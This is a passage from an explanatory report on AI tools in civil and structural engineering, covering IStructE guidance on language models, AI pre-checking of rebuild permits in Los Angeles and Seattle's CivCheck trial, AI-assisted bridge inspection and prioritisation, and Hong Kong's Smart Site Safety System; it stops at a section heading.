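*Calculation models*, published by the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers, advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior by giving it context, asking for one step at a time, requiring clause numbers, and confirming in the design code itself that the equations exist. It also advises them not to let the model do calculations, citing a ChatGPT answer from June 2025. That advice suits a chatbot better than an agent that passes the arithmetic to a solver.

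The guidance on checking is less outdated. According to IStructE, a designer may use a language model to look for omissions in their own work, but a competent chartered or licensed engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for its correctness. For more demanding checks on British road structures, the designer should record which language model they used, and the checker should avoid any tool based on the same one, since it may miss the same errors. Avoiding the same model can be hard because many firms' own tools are commercial models under another name.

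Jiang and colleagues' experiment gives another reason not to rely on a change of model alone. Their second judge was a different and stronger model, but most of the designs it accepted still broke the code. Both judges came from the same developer, so the experiment did not fully test independence. The judges lacked an analysis of the structure.

In present practice, the agent proposes a design and the solver checks it against its list of limits. A second engineer should check the model as well as the results. CROSS recommends that the checker of a slab see a three-dimensional, annotated view of the computer model, which would have shown that the blockwork wall had been modelled as a deep concrete beam. The engineer in charge decides whether to use the design, and under the IStructE guidance the person who used the language model is responsible for the quality of the work. Signing a design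 carries a separate legal duty. Jiang and colleagues say that no licensed engineer has reviewed their system's designs and that its certificate does not replace such a review.

The agent's role is to advise, although the physics program can reject a proposal without anyone's approval. The engineer keeps real control only if they can reopen the choices made during the design process. By the time PE-Loop returns a design, it may have added a core, changed the structural system and discarded a dozen alternatives. An engineer who sees only the final margins can reject the design, but has little basis for judging whether a different layout would have been better.

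## Checking building plans in Los Angeles

Even after an engineer is satisfied with a design, it usually needs a building permit. Before issuing one, a local authority checks the drawings against its zoning rules, which limit where a building may stand and how large it may be, and its building code, which sets minimum standards of safety and health. If the drawings break a rule, the authority returns them to the designer to correct and resubmit. Los Angeles had an unusual amount of this work after January 2025, when the Eaton and Palisades fires destroyed nearly 13,000 homes, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2026). The worst-hit places included Altadena, where the county issues permits, and Pacific Palisades, where the city does.

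### From announcement to pilot

In April 2025, California offered both governments eCheck, a plan checker made by the Australian firm Archistar. Cal OES promised in *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool* that the software would "instantly check designs against local zoning and building codes". Two charities, LA Rises and Steadfast LA, helped provide it for free, with contributions from Autodesk and Amazon. Steadfast LA's chairman, Rick Caruso, said AI could cut a process of weeks and months to hours or days. He wanted the software running within 30 days, according to The Real Deal's *Caruso nonprofit secures AI tools to hasten LA rebuilding* (2025).

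LA County opened a pilot of AI plan checking on 15 July 2025 for owners of fire-affected single-family homes in Altadena and Sunset Mesa (LA County, 2025). The city ran its own test in Pacific Palisades and invited homeowners, architects and builders to help train the software by submitting plans (Los Angeles Mayor's Office, *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*). The city's first version covered the simplified zoning rules for "like-for-like" rebuilds, which closely match the lost house. A September 2025 release added the zoning rules of a later emergency order, according to slides from LA County's public workshop *Rebuilding Together* (2026).

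Archistar has since renamed the product AI PreCheck. LA County still invites owners on its web page to join as "Early Adopters" and warns them that results may take up to 10 business days.

The wait is partly because people do some of the work. Gordon (2025), writing for Archistar, describes a six-person team in Los Angeles that had processed nearly 200 plans in about two months. Each plan went through three human reviews before a city or county planner saw it. A team member could finish a passing report in six hours, and officials would have it in less than a week.

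LA County has committed to finishing its first review of a complete application within 10 business days and later reviews within five, so waiting for the pre-check may delay an owner whose plans would have passed the first time. The pre-check helps when it prevents a round of corrections.

### Turning a rule into a check

A room-size rule shows how such software works. The International Residential Code, on which California bases its housing code, requires a bedroom to have at least 70 square feet of floor area and be at least 7 feet in each horizontal direction.

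The designer uploads the drawings as a PDF. The software has to find the floor plan among the sheets, recognise the walls and read the room labels, because the rule covers bedrooms but not cupboards. It then has to work out the scale. Suppose a bedroom is 1.6875 inches wide on a sheet drawn at 1:48. Its real width is 1.6875 × 48 = 81 inches, or 6 feet 9 inches. If the bedroom is 10 feet 8 inches long, its area is 72 square feet.

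The last steps are to apply the rule and report the result. The room's area of 72 square feet meets the minimum of 70, but its width of 6.75 feet is below the minimum of 7. A useful report gives the clause, the measurement and the place on the drawing, so that the designer can move the wall.

The comparison is simple, so most of the risk is in reading the drawing. If the walls are 4.5 inches thick and the software measures from the middle of one wall to the middle of the other, it will get a width of 7 feet 1.5 inches and pass the room. As with the structural models in the previous section, the result can be wrong even when the calculation is correct, because the software has the wrong description of the building.

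Sometimes no correct description of the old house survives. A like-for-like house in Los Angeles may be up to 10% taller than the one that burned down, but many of the old houses had only hand-drawn plans. Gordon reports that when the team can't find any permit history, it takes the old height from GIS, a digital mapping system. Suppose the old house was 20 feet tall, so the limit is 22 feet. If the map data put it at 21.5 feet, the software will allow 23.65 feet and pass a 23-foot house that should fail.

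Other rules are hard to check because there are so many of them. In a video published by Archistar (2026), the county planner Glenn Kam explains that a house in Altadena must satisfy the general zoning code, a residential design ordinance, standards for the wider planning area and standards for Altadena itself. Software is well suited to checking all of these if someone has encoded which rule prevails when two conflict.

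Whether a requirement applies can depend on its purpose. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, an evaluation of a different plan checker, describes a project on a site with steep slopes. Such a site normally needs a topographic survey, so the software flagged the missing document. City staff consulted their geotechnical colleagues and waived the survey because all the work was inside an existing basement and had nothing to do with the slopes.

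A programmer could add an exception for basements, but the next project might add a wall that doesn't affect the slope, or excavate a basement in a way that weakens it. Staff can ask what the survey is for and whether the project needs it, but comparing a width with 7 feet doesn't involve either question.

### What the software covers

The slides for LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), a workshop held in March, give examples of what Archistar's software can check, and they list what it can't yet check.

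| Part of the application | Covered in March 2026? |
|---|---|
| Zoning, including distance from boundaries, height, floor area, footprint and space to back out of a garage | Yes |
| Requirements for very high fire hazard zones; smoke and carbon monoxide alarms | Yes |
| Room sizes, ceiling heights, bathrooms, stairways, windows, light and ventilation | Yes |
| Structural plans and calculations | No |
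| Energy documents required by Title 24 of the state's regulations | No |
| Mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans | No |

The county began by using AI to check plans for zoning and for fire and life safety, and it hopes to use AI for more thorough checks later. LA County's *2025 LAC Unincorporated Area* defines a full set of building plans as including structural plans, calculations and energy documents, so the current checks leave out much of what a full set contains. A house with beams that are too weak could therefore receive a clean report from Archistar.

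County staff still review every application. A planner confirms that the project meets the zoning rules, and a plan checker in the public works department reviews the building plans, including the parts the software leaves out. After the plan checker approves the plans, other agencies must give any clearances the project needs before the county issues the permit. Inspectors visit the site during construction.

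The county has said little about how it tests the software. Both workshops included the question of how staff check its accuracy, but the slides give no method or result. The only detail in the city's slides is that the city works with Archistar on verification. Neither government appears to have published an error rate, and no independent one seems to exist. A useful error rate would need to separate the software's errors from those in the finished reports, because Archistar's staff may correct some mistakes before anyone in government sees them.

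### Faster reviews

The main figures on speed come from *Governor and LA Rises announce new online resource* (California Governor's Office, 2025). In Los Angeles County, average staff review time was 54% shorter for like-for-like rebuild applications with an Archistar report than for those without one. For other rebuilds, "permitting time" fell by more than 36%. Early results in the city showed similar reductions. The announcement mentions "hundreds of users" but doesn't give the number of applications or the method behind the figures.

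It is unclear what the 54% measures. A testimonial on Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* applies the same percentage to the time between a plan's submission and its clearance by the planning department. That time includes days when the plan sits in a queue, and it covers only the zoning stage. Archistar's founder, Benjamin Coorey, says in the company's video that the software saves applicants half the time they would normally take to get a permit. Nothing published so far supports a saving of that size over the whole process.

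A large time saving in zoning review is still plausible. Kam says in the same video that the software could "potentially" let him clear a plan in five or six days instead of ten to twelve. But owners chose whether to use the pre-check, and those who did may have had more organised architects or simpler houses. A fair test would be to offer the software to a random half of applicants, or at least to compare similar projects.

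There is even less evidence about corrections. Archistar promises in its slides to cut technical reviews from three or more to one, but neither government appears to have published how many rounds of review its users went through.

According to the Governor's Office, local governments issued permits overall nearly three times as fast after the fires as in the five years before them. But the state had also suspended environmental and coastal reviews for rebuilding, put off new building codes and given local agencies $4 million, partly for more staff. The county also let designers certify some simple projects themselves and approved more than two dozen ready-made house plans, according to CalMatters. Crosstown's *Palisades post-fire rebuilding efforts start to sputter* (2026) found it unclear how effective the city's own measures, including eCheck, had been.

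### Whether plan checking caused the delay

Checking plans was probably not the main cause of delay. LAEDC's *Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026), an economic briefing, estimates that an average of 79 days passed between application and permit. The Governor's Office puts the average time in local review at under 30 days. If review takes 30 days and the software removes 54% of it, the saving is 16 days, or about a fifth of the total. This estimate is rough, because the two averages come from different dates and methods. It is also high, because the software does not check the structural, energy or mechanical plans.

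But the calculation leaves out the time applicants spend on corrections, which a good pre-check should reduce. Pasadena Now reported that the county had returned some 300 plans for corrections. The county had also approved more than 50 permits that were waiting for applicants to act, and faster checking wouldn't speed those up.

Much of the remaining delay comes from coordination between agencies. David Shirley, a builder who lost his own home, told Crosstown that one house had needed 16 clearances. David Waite, a land-use lawyer, said the main hurdle in permitting was getting approvals from more than a dozen city departments. The county had the same problem, and acknowledged in a May memo that a delay at one agency held up approvals at the others (LA County, 2025). In the first section's terms, the software reduces the work within one act, but much of the difficulty is coordinative. According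 to Mott Smith of the Council of Infill Builders, San Diego has tried to address the coordination problem directly with software that lets every department comment on the same set of plans and see where comments conflict.

Many owners were not ready to apply. Amy Bodek, the county's planning director, told Michigan Public (2026) that delays came less from red tape than from waiting for insurance money, without which owners can't pay an architect. Bodek has an obvious interest in saying so, but survivors said much the same. The California Community Foundation's *Housing Support Running Out for LA Fire Survivors as Rebuilding Costs Soar* reports a survey of more than 2,000 of them, in which the largest obstacle was the gap between insurance payments and the cost of rebuilding. Homeowners put that gap at about $660,000 on average.

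By April 2026, LAEDC found that about 27% of the destroyed structures had rebuilding permits, but only 0.47% had been rebuilt. Some gap was inevitable because a house takes many months to build. Later in the year, LA County's *Rising from the Ashes* reported 122 homes rebuilt and more than 1,900 under construction.

### Seattle's test

Seattle has published the kind of accuracy figures that Los Angeles lacks. Between March and October 2025, it tested CivCheck, which uses AI to read the documents and then applies fixed rules to the extracted data. The city ran the test outside its live permit system and covered only small residential buildings, such as houses and townhouses.

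The first part concerned intake, when staff check that an application is complete. CivCheck's employees ran 29 past applications through 34 automated checks. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting these applications, but the checks did not cover 35 of them. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55 reasons, or 87%, which is the figure the city reports. Those 48 are 53% of all the reasons staff had recorded. The software also flagged four missing surveys that staff had waived, including the one for the basement project.

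In the second part, city reviewers assessed 57 live applications in the usual way and then looked at CivCheck's 1,262 verdicts. The verdicts matched the reviewers' final decisions 91.7% of the time. The software failed something the reviewers approved in 1.9% of checks, and passed something they wanted corrected in 6.4%.

That last figure comes to about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application. It is more serious than it looks because it is a share of all the checks, most of which were probably for things that the designer had got right. Seattle does not give the share of real violations that CivCheck missed. If the reviewers had required 200 corrections among the 1,262 checks, 81 misses would be about 40% of them, and if they had required 400, about 20%. In these results, the reviewers count as correct whenever they disagreed with the software, although reviewers make mistakes too.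 The city says that accuracy improved during the test as CivCheck adjusted its checks.

Designers often make simple mistakes. Smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms each caused problems in 44% of the applications sampled for fire, safety and structural review. Alarm checks are well suited to automation, and Los Angeles checks both types. Seattle's structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues about using AI to assess complex engineering.

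Seattle's estimates of time saved are modeled rather than observed. The median application in the intake sample took 54.5 days to pass. Seattle estimates that this would have fallen to 29 days if applicants had first fixed everything CivCheck could detect, and to 8 days if the software had covered every intake check. The later, more detailed plan review would fall from 161 days to between 117 and 146. About six teams work on that stage at once, so speeding up one team doesn't shorten the review if another is slower.

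Based on these results, the city recommended a live pilot that would check only for completeness. Applicants could choose whether to use it and would go through the normal review either way. The city interviewed 20 builders, architects and others, some of whom worried that a poor tool would become one more hurdle. Other cities are also trying pre-screening. In October 2026, Spokane offered people rebuilding after fires in August a free service from another company, Permittable (KXLY, *Spokane and AI software partner to offer free permit pre-screening*, 2026).

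### Who approves the plans

In Los Angeles, Archistar's software and staff check part of the plan drawn up by the owner's designer, who decides what to change before submitting it. County or city officials then review the plan themselves and decide whether to issue a permit. The AI's report is only advice to the designer and the officials. The pre-check is voluntary, so it can't block an application, and officials don't have to approve a plan that passes. The designer remains responsible for the plans, and the local government for its decision. This division works only if officials keep looking for problems the report doesn't mention, and automation bias makes that less likely. Seattle's staff similarly worried that checklists might lead reviewers to look only at the listed items.

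Archistar's workshop slides describe a further step, in which some cities allow "full automated approval" with no technical review by officials. At Seattle's rate of 1.4 missed corrections per application, many houses with faults in their plans would then receive permits. The risk would be smaller for a permit that depended only on a few measurements, if the city had separately tested how well the software checks them.

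Self-certification, in which the designer certifies that a plan meets the code, also removes the official's review. Smith argues in Crosstown that plan checking adds months and tens of thousands of dollars without meaningfully changing outcomes, and that a licensed, insured architect or engineer should know the code well enough to comply with it. The alternative to automated approval may therefore be a designer's signature rather than an official's review. But a designer who certifies a plan can lose their licence and has insurance to pay for mistakes, so someone is still accountable for the decision. Before letting software approve plans, a city would have to decide who would take on that responsibility.

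## Inspecting and rating bridges

Unlike a plan checker, who compares drawings with rules before anyone builds, a bridge inspector judges a structure that is already carrying traffic and wearing out. *Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization* (Samsami and Khajehdehi, 2026) puts the number of US highway bridges at more than 620,000. Most of them get a routine inspection at least once every 24 months.

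An inspection involves five decisions. On an old steel bridge, the inspector first decides where to look, for example at the welds where strengthening plates end on the girders. The inspector then decides whether a dark line at one weld is a crack or a scratch in the paint. If it is a crack, the inspector judges how severe it is from its length, its position and any growth since the last visit. Next, the inspector gives a condition rating from 0 to 9 to each main component: the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure of piers and abutments. A 9 means excellent, and 4 or less means poor. Finally, the owner decides whether to repair the bridge, limit the weight of vehicles on it or close it.

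The later decisions depend on the earlier ones, because a crack that the inspector misses can't lower the rating or prompt a repair. AI systems now attempt the first four decisions.

### How well people inspect bridges

The main evidence on routine inspections comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001). The agency had 49 inspectors from 25 states do ten tasks on seven bridges. Together, the inspectors gave each component between four and five different ratings on average, and six in one case.

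FHWA estimated that 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average for the component and 95% within two, as on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On such a curve, two inspectors chosen at random would give the same component the same rating little more than a quarter of the time. The inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, tending to rate good components too low and bad ones too high, so many ratings fell between 5 and 7.

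Inspectors did worse at finding small defects up close. In more than 300 inspections of welded details with small signs of cracking, they correctly identified the signs in 12. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 findings. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

Another task was to map delamination, where layers of concrete have separated beneath the surface of a deck. Inspectors find it by dragging a chain across the deck and listening for a hollow sound. About 19% of the test deck was delaminated, but only five of 22 teams came within five percentage points of that figure. FHWA then overlaid the teams' maps. Areas marked by at least one team covered 69% of the deck, while areas marked by at least five teams covered 21% and were roughly in the right places. Pooling the 22 maps removed much of the individual error, though no agency sends that many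 teams to one bridge.

In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues at Purdue University later measured how the chance of detecting a crack depends on its length. They hung steel specimens from a frame about 25 feet above the ground and asked 30 inspectors to examine them from a lift. The 147 painted specimens contained 70 cracks. Inspectors found 46% of the cracks between half an inch and an inch long, and 91% of those between 5 and 5.5 inches. A curve fitted to all the results gives a 1-inch crack a 50% chance of detection and a 5.5-inch crack a 90% chance.

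The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, the best found 60, and the worst found 22. The average inspector also reported 90 cracks that did not exist, so about two in three reports were false. Inspectors who reported more false cracks did not find more real ones, and more years of experience did not help. Eleven inspectors also looked from the ground and found 4% of the cracks, although the girders hid some cracks from view.

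All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of which was 3.25 inches long. If each inspector had an independent 50% chance of finding that crack, the probability that all 30 would miss it would be less than one in a billion. Some cracks are evidently hard for everybody to find, perhaps because of where they are, and a second inspector will not help much with those. A camera and an image model might help, but only if they find cracks that people miss. An AI system with a modest detection rate could therefore be more useful than one with a high rate that finds only the obvious cracks.

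### How image models find and measure defects

An image model learns from photographs in which people have marked the defects. During training, the software compares its own marks with theirs and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the difference. Some models draw a box around each defect and give a confidence score. Others use segmentation, which labels every pixel and so also shows the defect's outline.

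Inspectors at Michigan's transportation department take thousands of photographs, and the department stores most of them with little description. Attanayake, Battu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing*, demonstrated a system that could sort this archive. One model labels the pixels that belong to parts such as girders, bearings and piers. Another draws boxes around 18 types of damage, including cracks, corrosion and spalling, where pieces of concrete have broken away. The researchers trained each model on more than 10,000 images. The system also finds duplicate photographs and reads the signs that show a bridge's weight limit, with an accuracy above 90%.

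The model that identifies bridge parts labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, but its average overlap score was only 70%. The overlap score, known as intersection over union, is:

IoU = pixels marked by both the model and a person / pixels marked by either

For example, suppose a photograph of a million pixels contains a crack that covers 400. The model marks 500 pixels, of which 350 are part of the crack. The overlap is 350 / (400 + 500 − 350), or 64%. But only 200 of the million pixels have the wrong label, so the pixel accuracy is 99.98%. A model that marked nothing would score 99.96%. Pixel accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance on small features such as cracks.

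Michigan's system lets the user set the confidence score below which it hides a detection. Raising this threshold hides more false detections but also more real defects, while lowering it shows more of both, and someone has to spend time checking them all. A published detection rate means little without the number of false alarms at the same setting, so the Purdue inspectors' 90 false reports matter as much as their 46 correct ones.

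Attanayake and colleagues also tried two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both described the photographs well but sometimes invented details, gave different answers on different runs and could not draw accurate boxes. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so this result may be out of date.

After finding a crack, the software has to measure it. The Bridge Engineering Center's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025) describes how researchers at Iowa State University did this in stages. A neural network locates the defect, a second program traces its extent by adding neighbouring pixels that look alike, and camera calibration converts pixels into lengths. The researchers report a low margin of error against field measurements, and more detail when the drone flew closer.

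Cracks are harder to measure from farther away because each pixel covers a wider patch of concrete. When a drone photographs a bridge deck from 3 to 5 metres away, a typical pixel might cover 1.2 millimetres. At that scale, a crack three pixels wide is 3.6 millimetres wide, and misplacing its edge by one pixel changes the measured width by a third. A crack 0.3 millimetres wide fills only a quarter of a pixel and may appear as a faint grey line or not at all. A better model can extract more information from a faint line, but taking a closer photograph is more reliable.

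### From defects to a rating

Even if software detected defects perfectly, most of the rating would still be undecided. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a 1-inch crack in a weld that joins the tension flange of a critical girder is more dangerous than a 3-inch crack in the web of one girder among many. The longer crack is easier to find and measure, but the shorter one could quickly break the member. To rank them correctly, the software would have to account for what each member does and what would happen if it broke.

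A rating also describes a whole component, so the inspector has to combine the severity of the damage with how far it has spread, as FHWA notes in a summary of its 2001 study. Some of the damage may not be visible. A delaminated deck, for example, can look sound in an ordinary photograph.

New Mexico's drone pilot, which Almasi, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Development of UAS-enabled Bridge Deck Inspection System from Investigation to Implementation*, describe, went all the way from photographs to a rating. Its software splits each photograph of a deck into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network compresses the 4,096 brightness values in a square into 200 numbers and then tries to rebuild the square from them. The researchers trained it on 36,000 squares of sound concrete, so it should rebuild sound concrete well and damaged concrete badly. The error for a square is the average squared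 difference between the original brightness x and the rebuilt brightness y, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

error = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₄₀₉₆ − y₄₀₉₆)²] / 4096

A square counts as abnormal if its error exceeds 0.015. The software then calculates the deck's average error, the percentage of abnormal squares, and a severity score based on how far the errors exceed the threshold. The researchers used trial and error to set the range of each measure for each rating.

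This method detects concrete that looks unusual rather than concrete that is weak, so it can miss a crack and flag a harmless stain. Suppose a crack two pixels wide runs straight across a square, covering 128 pixels, or about 3% of it. If the network rebuilds those pixels with a brightness error of 0.5 and the rest perfectly, the error for the square is 0.03 × 0.5², or about 0.008, and the square passes as normal. If a harmless stain covers half of another square and the network gets its brightness wrong by 0.2, the error is 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02, and the square counts as abnormal.

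The program's ratings matched the official ones on six of seven bridges. The table below shows the rating each measure would give by itself, according to the researchers' ranges.

| Bridge | By average error | By abnormal area | By severity score | Program's rating | Official rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5838 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 5839 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5840 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
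| 5841 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6455 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6456 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 4 | 5 |

The three measures give different ratings for several bridges. For bridge 5838, two of the three indicate an excellent deck, but the program rated it 6. Using the lowest of the three ratings would produce that 6, but it would also rate bridge 6456 as critical, and the program gave that bridge a 4. Using the majority rating would give bridge 6456 a 4 but bridge 5838 a 9. Neither rule produces all seven of the program's ratings.

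The test was also easy. Four of the seven official ratings were 5 and the rest were 4 or 6, so rating every bridge 5 would have matched four of them and missed the others by one point. Exact agreement on six of seven is also better than one would expect from a second human inspector, based on FHWA's figures, which suggests some luck or tuning to the official ratings. Almasi and colleagues did choose the 0.015 threshold partly because it fitted official ratings in the state.

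The researchers suggest that bridge 6456, the one mismatch, may have damage that the official inspection has not yet recorded. But inspectors often differ by a point, so the disagreement could as easily come from the official rating or from the software. To find out, the researchers would need several inspectors to rate the deck independently, and a chain survey or another test of the deck below its surface.

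More training data would help, but serious defects are rare. *Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, funded by seven states, that used drones and crawling robots to inspect 59 bridges. The project's image model detected weld defects in real time, but the bridges had too few defects, of too few types, to train software that could support maintenance decisions.

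### Choosing where to look

AI can also affect an inspection before it starts. In a California trial, UC Berkeley researchers programmed a drone to photograph two bridges from viewpoints that people had chosen, according to Caltrans' *Development of Autonomous Drone Inspection for Bridge Maintenance* (2025). The drone planned its own path between viewpoints and avoided obstacles, while people handled take-off and landing and told it when to move on. The photographs closely matched previews from a computer model of each bridge. The trial did not test whether software can find defects or choose which parts of a bridge matter.

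An agency with thousands of bridges also has to decide which ones to visit first. Federal rules now allow inspection intervals to depend on risk, so a good ranking is more useful than before. Samsami and Khajehdehi tested whether a language model could produce one. They gave their agent the 2021 record of each bridge in Connecticut, including its ratings, age and traffic, along with passages from inspection standards. For each bridge, the agent returned a priority score from 0 to 100, a recommended interval and a written reason. The researchers then checked which bridges had deteriorated by 2025.

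The study compared the agent with three other methods on 3,365 bridges: the ordinary two-year calendar with a flag for poor bridges, a simple index that is a weighted sum of factors such as condition and age, and a statistical model trained on the same kind of data. The first three columns of figures below give the probability that a method ranks a bridge that deteriorated above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of each method's top 300 bridges that fell into poor condition.

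| Method | Any component declined | Deck declined | Fell into poor condition | Top 300 that fell into poor condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 2.3% |
| Simple index | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.709 | 4.0% |
| Statistical model | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 2.3% |
| Agent | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.705 | 1.7% |

The agent did about as well as the simple index on the first three measures, and its scores correlated closely with the index's (0.85). It did worse at the top of the list, where its first 300 bridges included about five that fell into poor condition, compared with 12 for the index and about seven for a random choice. One likely reason is that the agent gave high scores to bridges that were already poor and so could not fall into that category. An agency would want to visit those bridges anyway, so this measure may understate the agent's performance. Even so, these results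 give no reason to prefer the agent to the index, which an engineer could calculate in a spreadsheet.

The comparison with the statistical model is less certain. Samsami and Khajehdehi report scores for that model of 0.615 for decks and 0.521 for falling into poor condition in their results, but 0.68 and 0.83 in their conclusion. If the higher figures are right, the statistical model was the best method on both outcomes, and the paper is wrong to claim that the more transparent methods beat it on falling into poor condition.

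None of the methods predicted small declines well. A drop of one point may mean only that a different inspector rated the bridge, and better AI can't remove that noise from the records. Predicting future ratings from past ones therefore partly means predicting inspectors' habits.

The researchers think the agent's main advantage is its written reasons. A licensed bridge engineer reviewed 100 of them without knowing what had happened to the bridges, and rated 79 excellent, 19 good and two weak. The engineer's most frequent complaint was that the agent gave too little weight to scour, in which flowing water washes away the ground around a foundation. This is a serious fault because scour can bring down a bridge with little warning. The engineer also noted that the records lacked repair histories. Clear reasons make it easier for an engineer to spot such faults, but reviewers can approve of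 nearly every reason even when the agent's ranking is no better than a simple formula's.

### Measured and projected savings

The best-documented savings come from drones and digital paperwork. U.S. DOT's *Combining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) with Advanced Digital Workflows* (2026) summarises a New York State Thruway Authority comparison of conventional and drone-assisted inspections in Buffalo. On one bridge, the inspection cost fell from $11,200 to $4,200. The drone reduced the need for lane closures, bucket trucks and staff. The Authority estimated the total saving on that bridge at $38,000, a figure that includes more than direct costs.

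The larger figures are projections. The Authority expects annual operating costs to fall from $12.07 million to $1.8 million across the Thruway, and from $66.4 million to $34.32 million across the state. The projected cut for the Thruway is 85%, compared with the 63% measured on the single bridge. Statewide, the Authority projects total savings of more than $219 million a year, but only about $32 million of that comes from lower operating costs. Most of the rest depends on the value placed on safety and on drivers' time. The projected 60% reduction in hours of hazardous work is also an extrapolation from the prototype.

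The comparison measured cost and time but not how many defects each method found. A cheaper inspection that misses more cracks could cost more in the end. The figures also do not show what AI would add, because most of the saving comes from getting a camera to the steel without a truck and from writing reports faster.

California and several other states are funding a project to give bridge inspectors AI assistance during inspections. Caltrans' *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a headset that displays suspected cracks and corrosion as holograms fixed to the surface of the bridge. An image model first marks regions where damage may exist, and a second program examines video of a suspected crack to refine the result. The inspector can then look at the steel and decide whether the damage is real. A database stores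 each finding so that later inspectors can see whether a crack has grown.

The project runs from October 2024 to September 2027, with tests planned in a University of Kansas laboratory and on bridges in the participating states. By May 2026 the team had improved its crack and corrosion models, but Caltrans gave no detection rates or measured savings. Caltrans expects considerable savings if drones can find fatigue cracks from a distance and federal rules change to allow it. Inspectors now have to come within arm's length of the most critical steel members.

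### What the federal standards leave to AI

The National Bridge Inspection Standards are the federal rules for bridges on public roads. Their section *Inspection procedures* (eCFR) requires at least one qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part "at all times" during initial, routine, in-depth and underwater inspections, among others. An engineer who watches drone video from an office does not satisfy this rule.

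The rules are stricter still for nonredundant steel tension members, which need a hands-on inspection. The eCFR defines these as main steel members in tension that have no backup if they break. The Purdue results support this rule, since inspectors found 65% of the cracks in painted steel from a lift and almost none from the ground. But the results do not show that a drone hovering a metre away would do worse than a person in a lift. An agency that wants the rule changed could test both on the same specimens.

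Outside those limits, the standards leave a good deal of room for AI. They allow advanced technologies as inspection equipment, and the trade magazine ENR reported that the 2022 revision set no new requirements for drone inspections. A team leader can use software to plan the photographs, mark possible cracks, measure them, compare them with earlier visits and draft a rating. Michigan's sign reader could also help states meet their duty to replace a missing or illegible weight-limit sign within 30 days of learning about it.

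To decide whether to restrict or close a bridge, engineers separately calculate the load it can safely carry, using its condition as one of the inputs. If the bridge needs a weight limit, the state must put up signs within 30 days. Each state also sets criteria for closure and must immediately close any bridge that meets them. A bridge that can't carry 3 tons must close regardless of the state's criteria. Because these limits are definite, the risk comes mostly from errors in the inputs. If the software misses corrosion in a girder, a bridge that should have closed may stay open.

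The AI suggests defects, measurements and perhaps a rating, and the team leader checks them against the bridge and decides what goes in the report. The standards require "personnel" other than the report's author to carry out the quality review, so software can only help the reviewer. The state or other authority decides on repairs, limits and closures, and must tell FHWA within 24 hours of discovering certain critical defects on major highways. A state may delegate inspection work to a city or county but remains responsible for it, according to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023).

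The AI is only advising as long as the team leader still examines the places it has not marked. Otherwise, the AI and the team leader share the inspection. The rule requiring the team leader to take an active part does not prevent this, because a team leader can be present and busy all day while checking only the places the software marked.

The standards also don't set a minimum detection rate, for people or for software. Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test, and suggest several ways to mark it. One would require an inspector to find half of the cracks shorter than an inch, 65% of those between 1 and 3 inches, and 80% of the longer ones. Others would account for how dangerous each type of crack is, or would penalise false reports. An agency could give an AI system the same test before letting a team leader rely on it. It could also test inspectors with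 and without the software, to learn whether the software helps them find cracks they miss on their own.

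## Watching for hazards on construction sites

Many hazards on a construction site last only seconds, whereas a crack in a bridge can last for years, so an inspector who misses it on one visit may find it on the next. In June 2026, a project manager in Hong Kong was supervising asphalt work on a sports ground when a reversing compactor ran him over and killed him, according to the Labour Department's *Run Over by a Reversing Compactor*. Cameras and sensors can monitor every machine on a site all day, which no safety officer can do.

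### Hong Kong's Smart Site Safety System

Hong Kong requires many contractors to install this kind of equipment. Since February 2023, contractors on public works contracts worth more than HK$30 million (about US$3.8 million) have had to use the Smart Site Safety System, or 4S, according to the Office of The Ombudsman's *Government’s Regulation of Occupational Safety and Health in Construction Industry* (2025). Since July 2024, the Buildings Department has required private projects above the same value to fit only the alert systems for mobile machines and tower cranes. It imposes this condition when it first approves a building's superstructure plans or a major revision to them, so projects approved earlier may not have to comply.

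By August 2026, about 80% of Hong Kong's construction sites had smart safety systems, according to RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026). Of these, 60% had earned an official label for using them properly. The development secretary, Bernadette Linn, wants the systems on every site.

The system has ten measures, only some of which use AI. The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption* describes three that rely on image recognition: cameras on mobile machines, cameras around tower cranes, and general site cameras that check for problems such as missing helmets and people in restricted areas. The other measures include wristbands that track a worker's location and heart rate, gas detectors for confined spaces, electronic locks, digital work permits and virtual reality safety training. A central platform collects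 the data and alerts.

### From an image to an intervention

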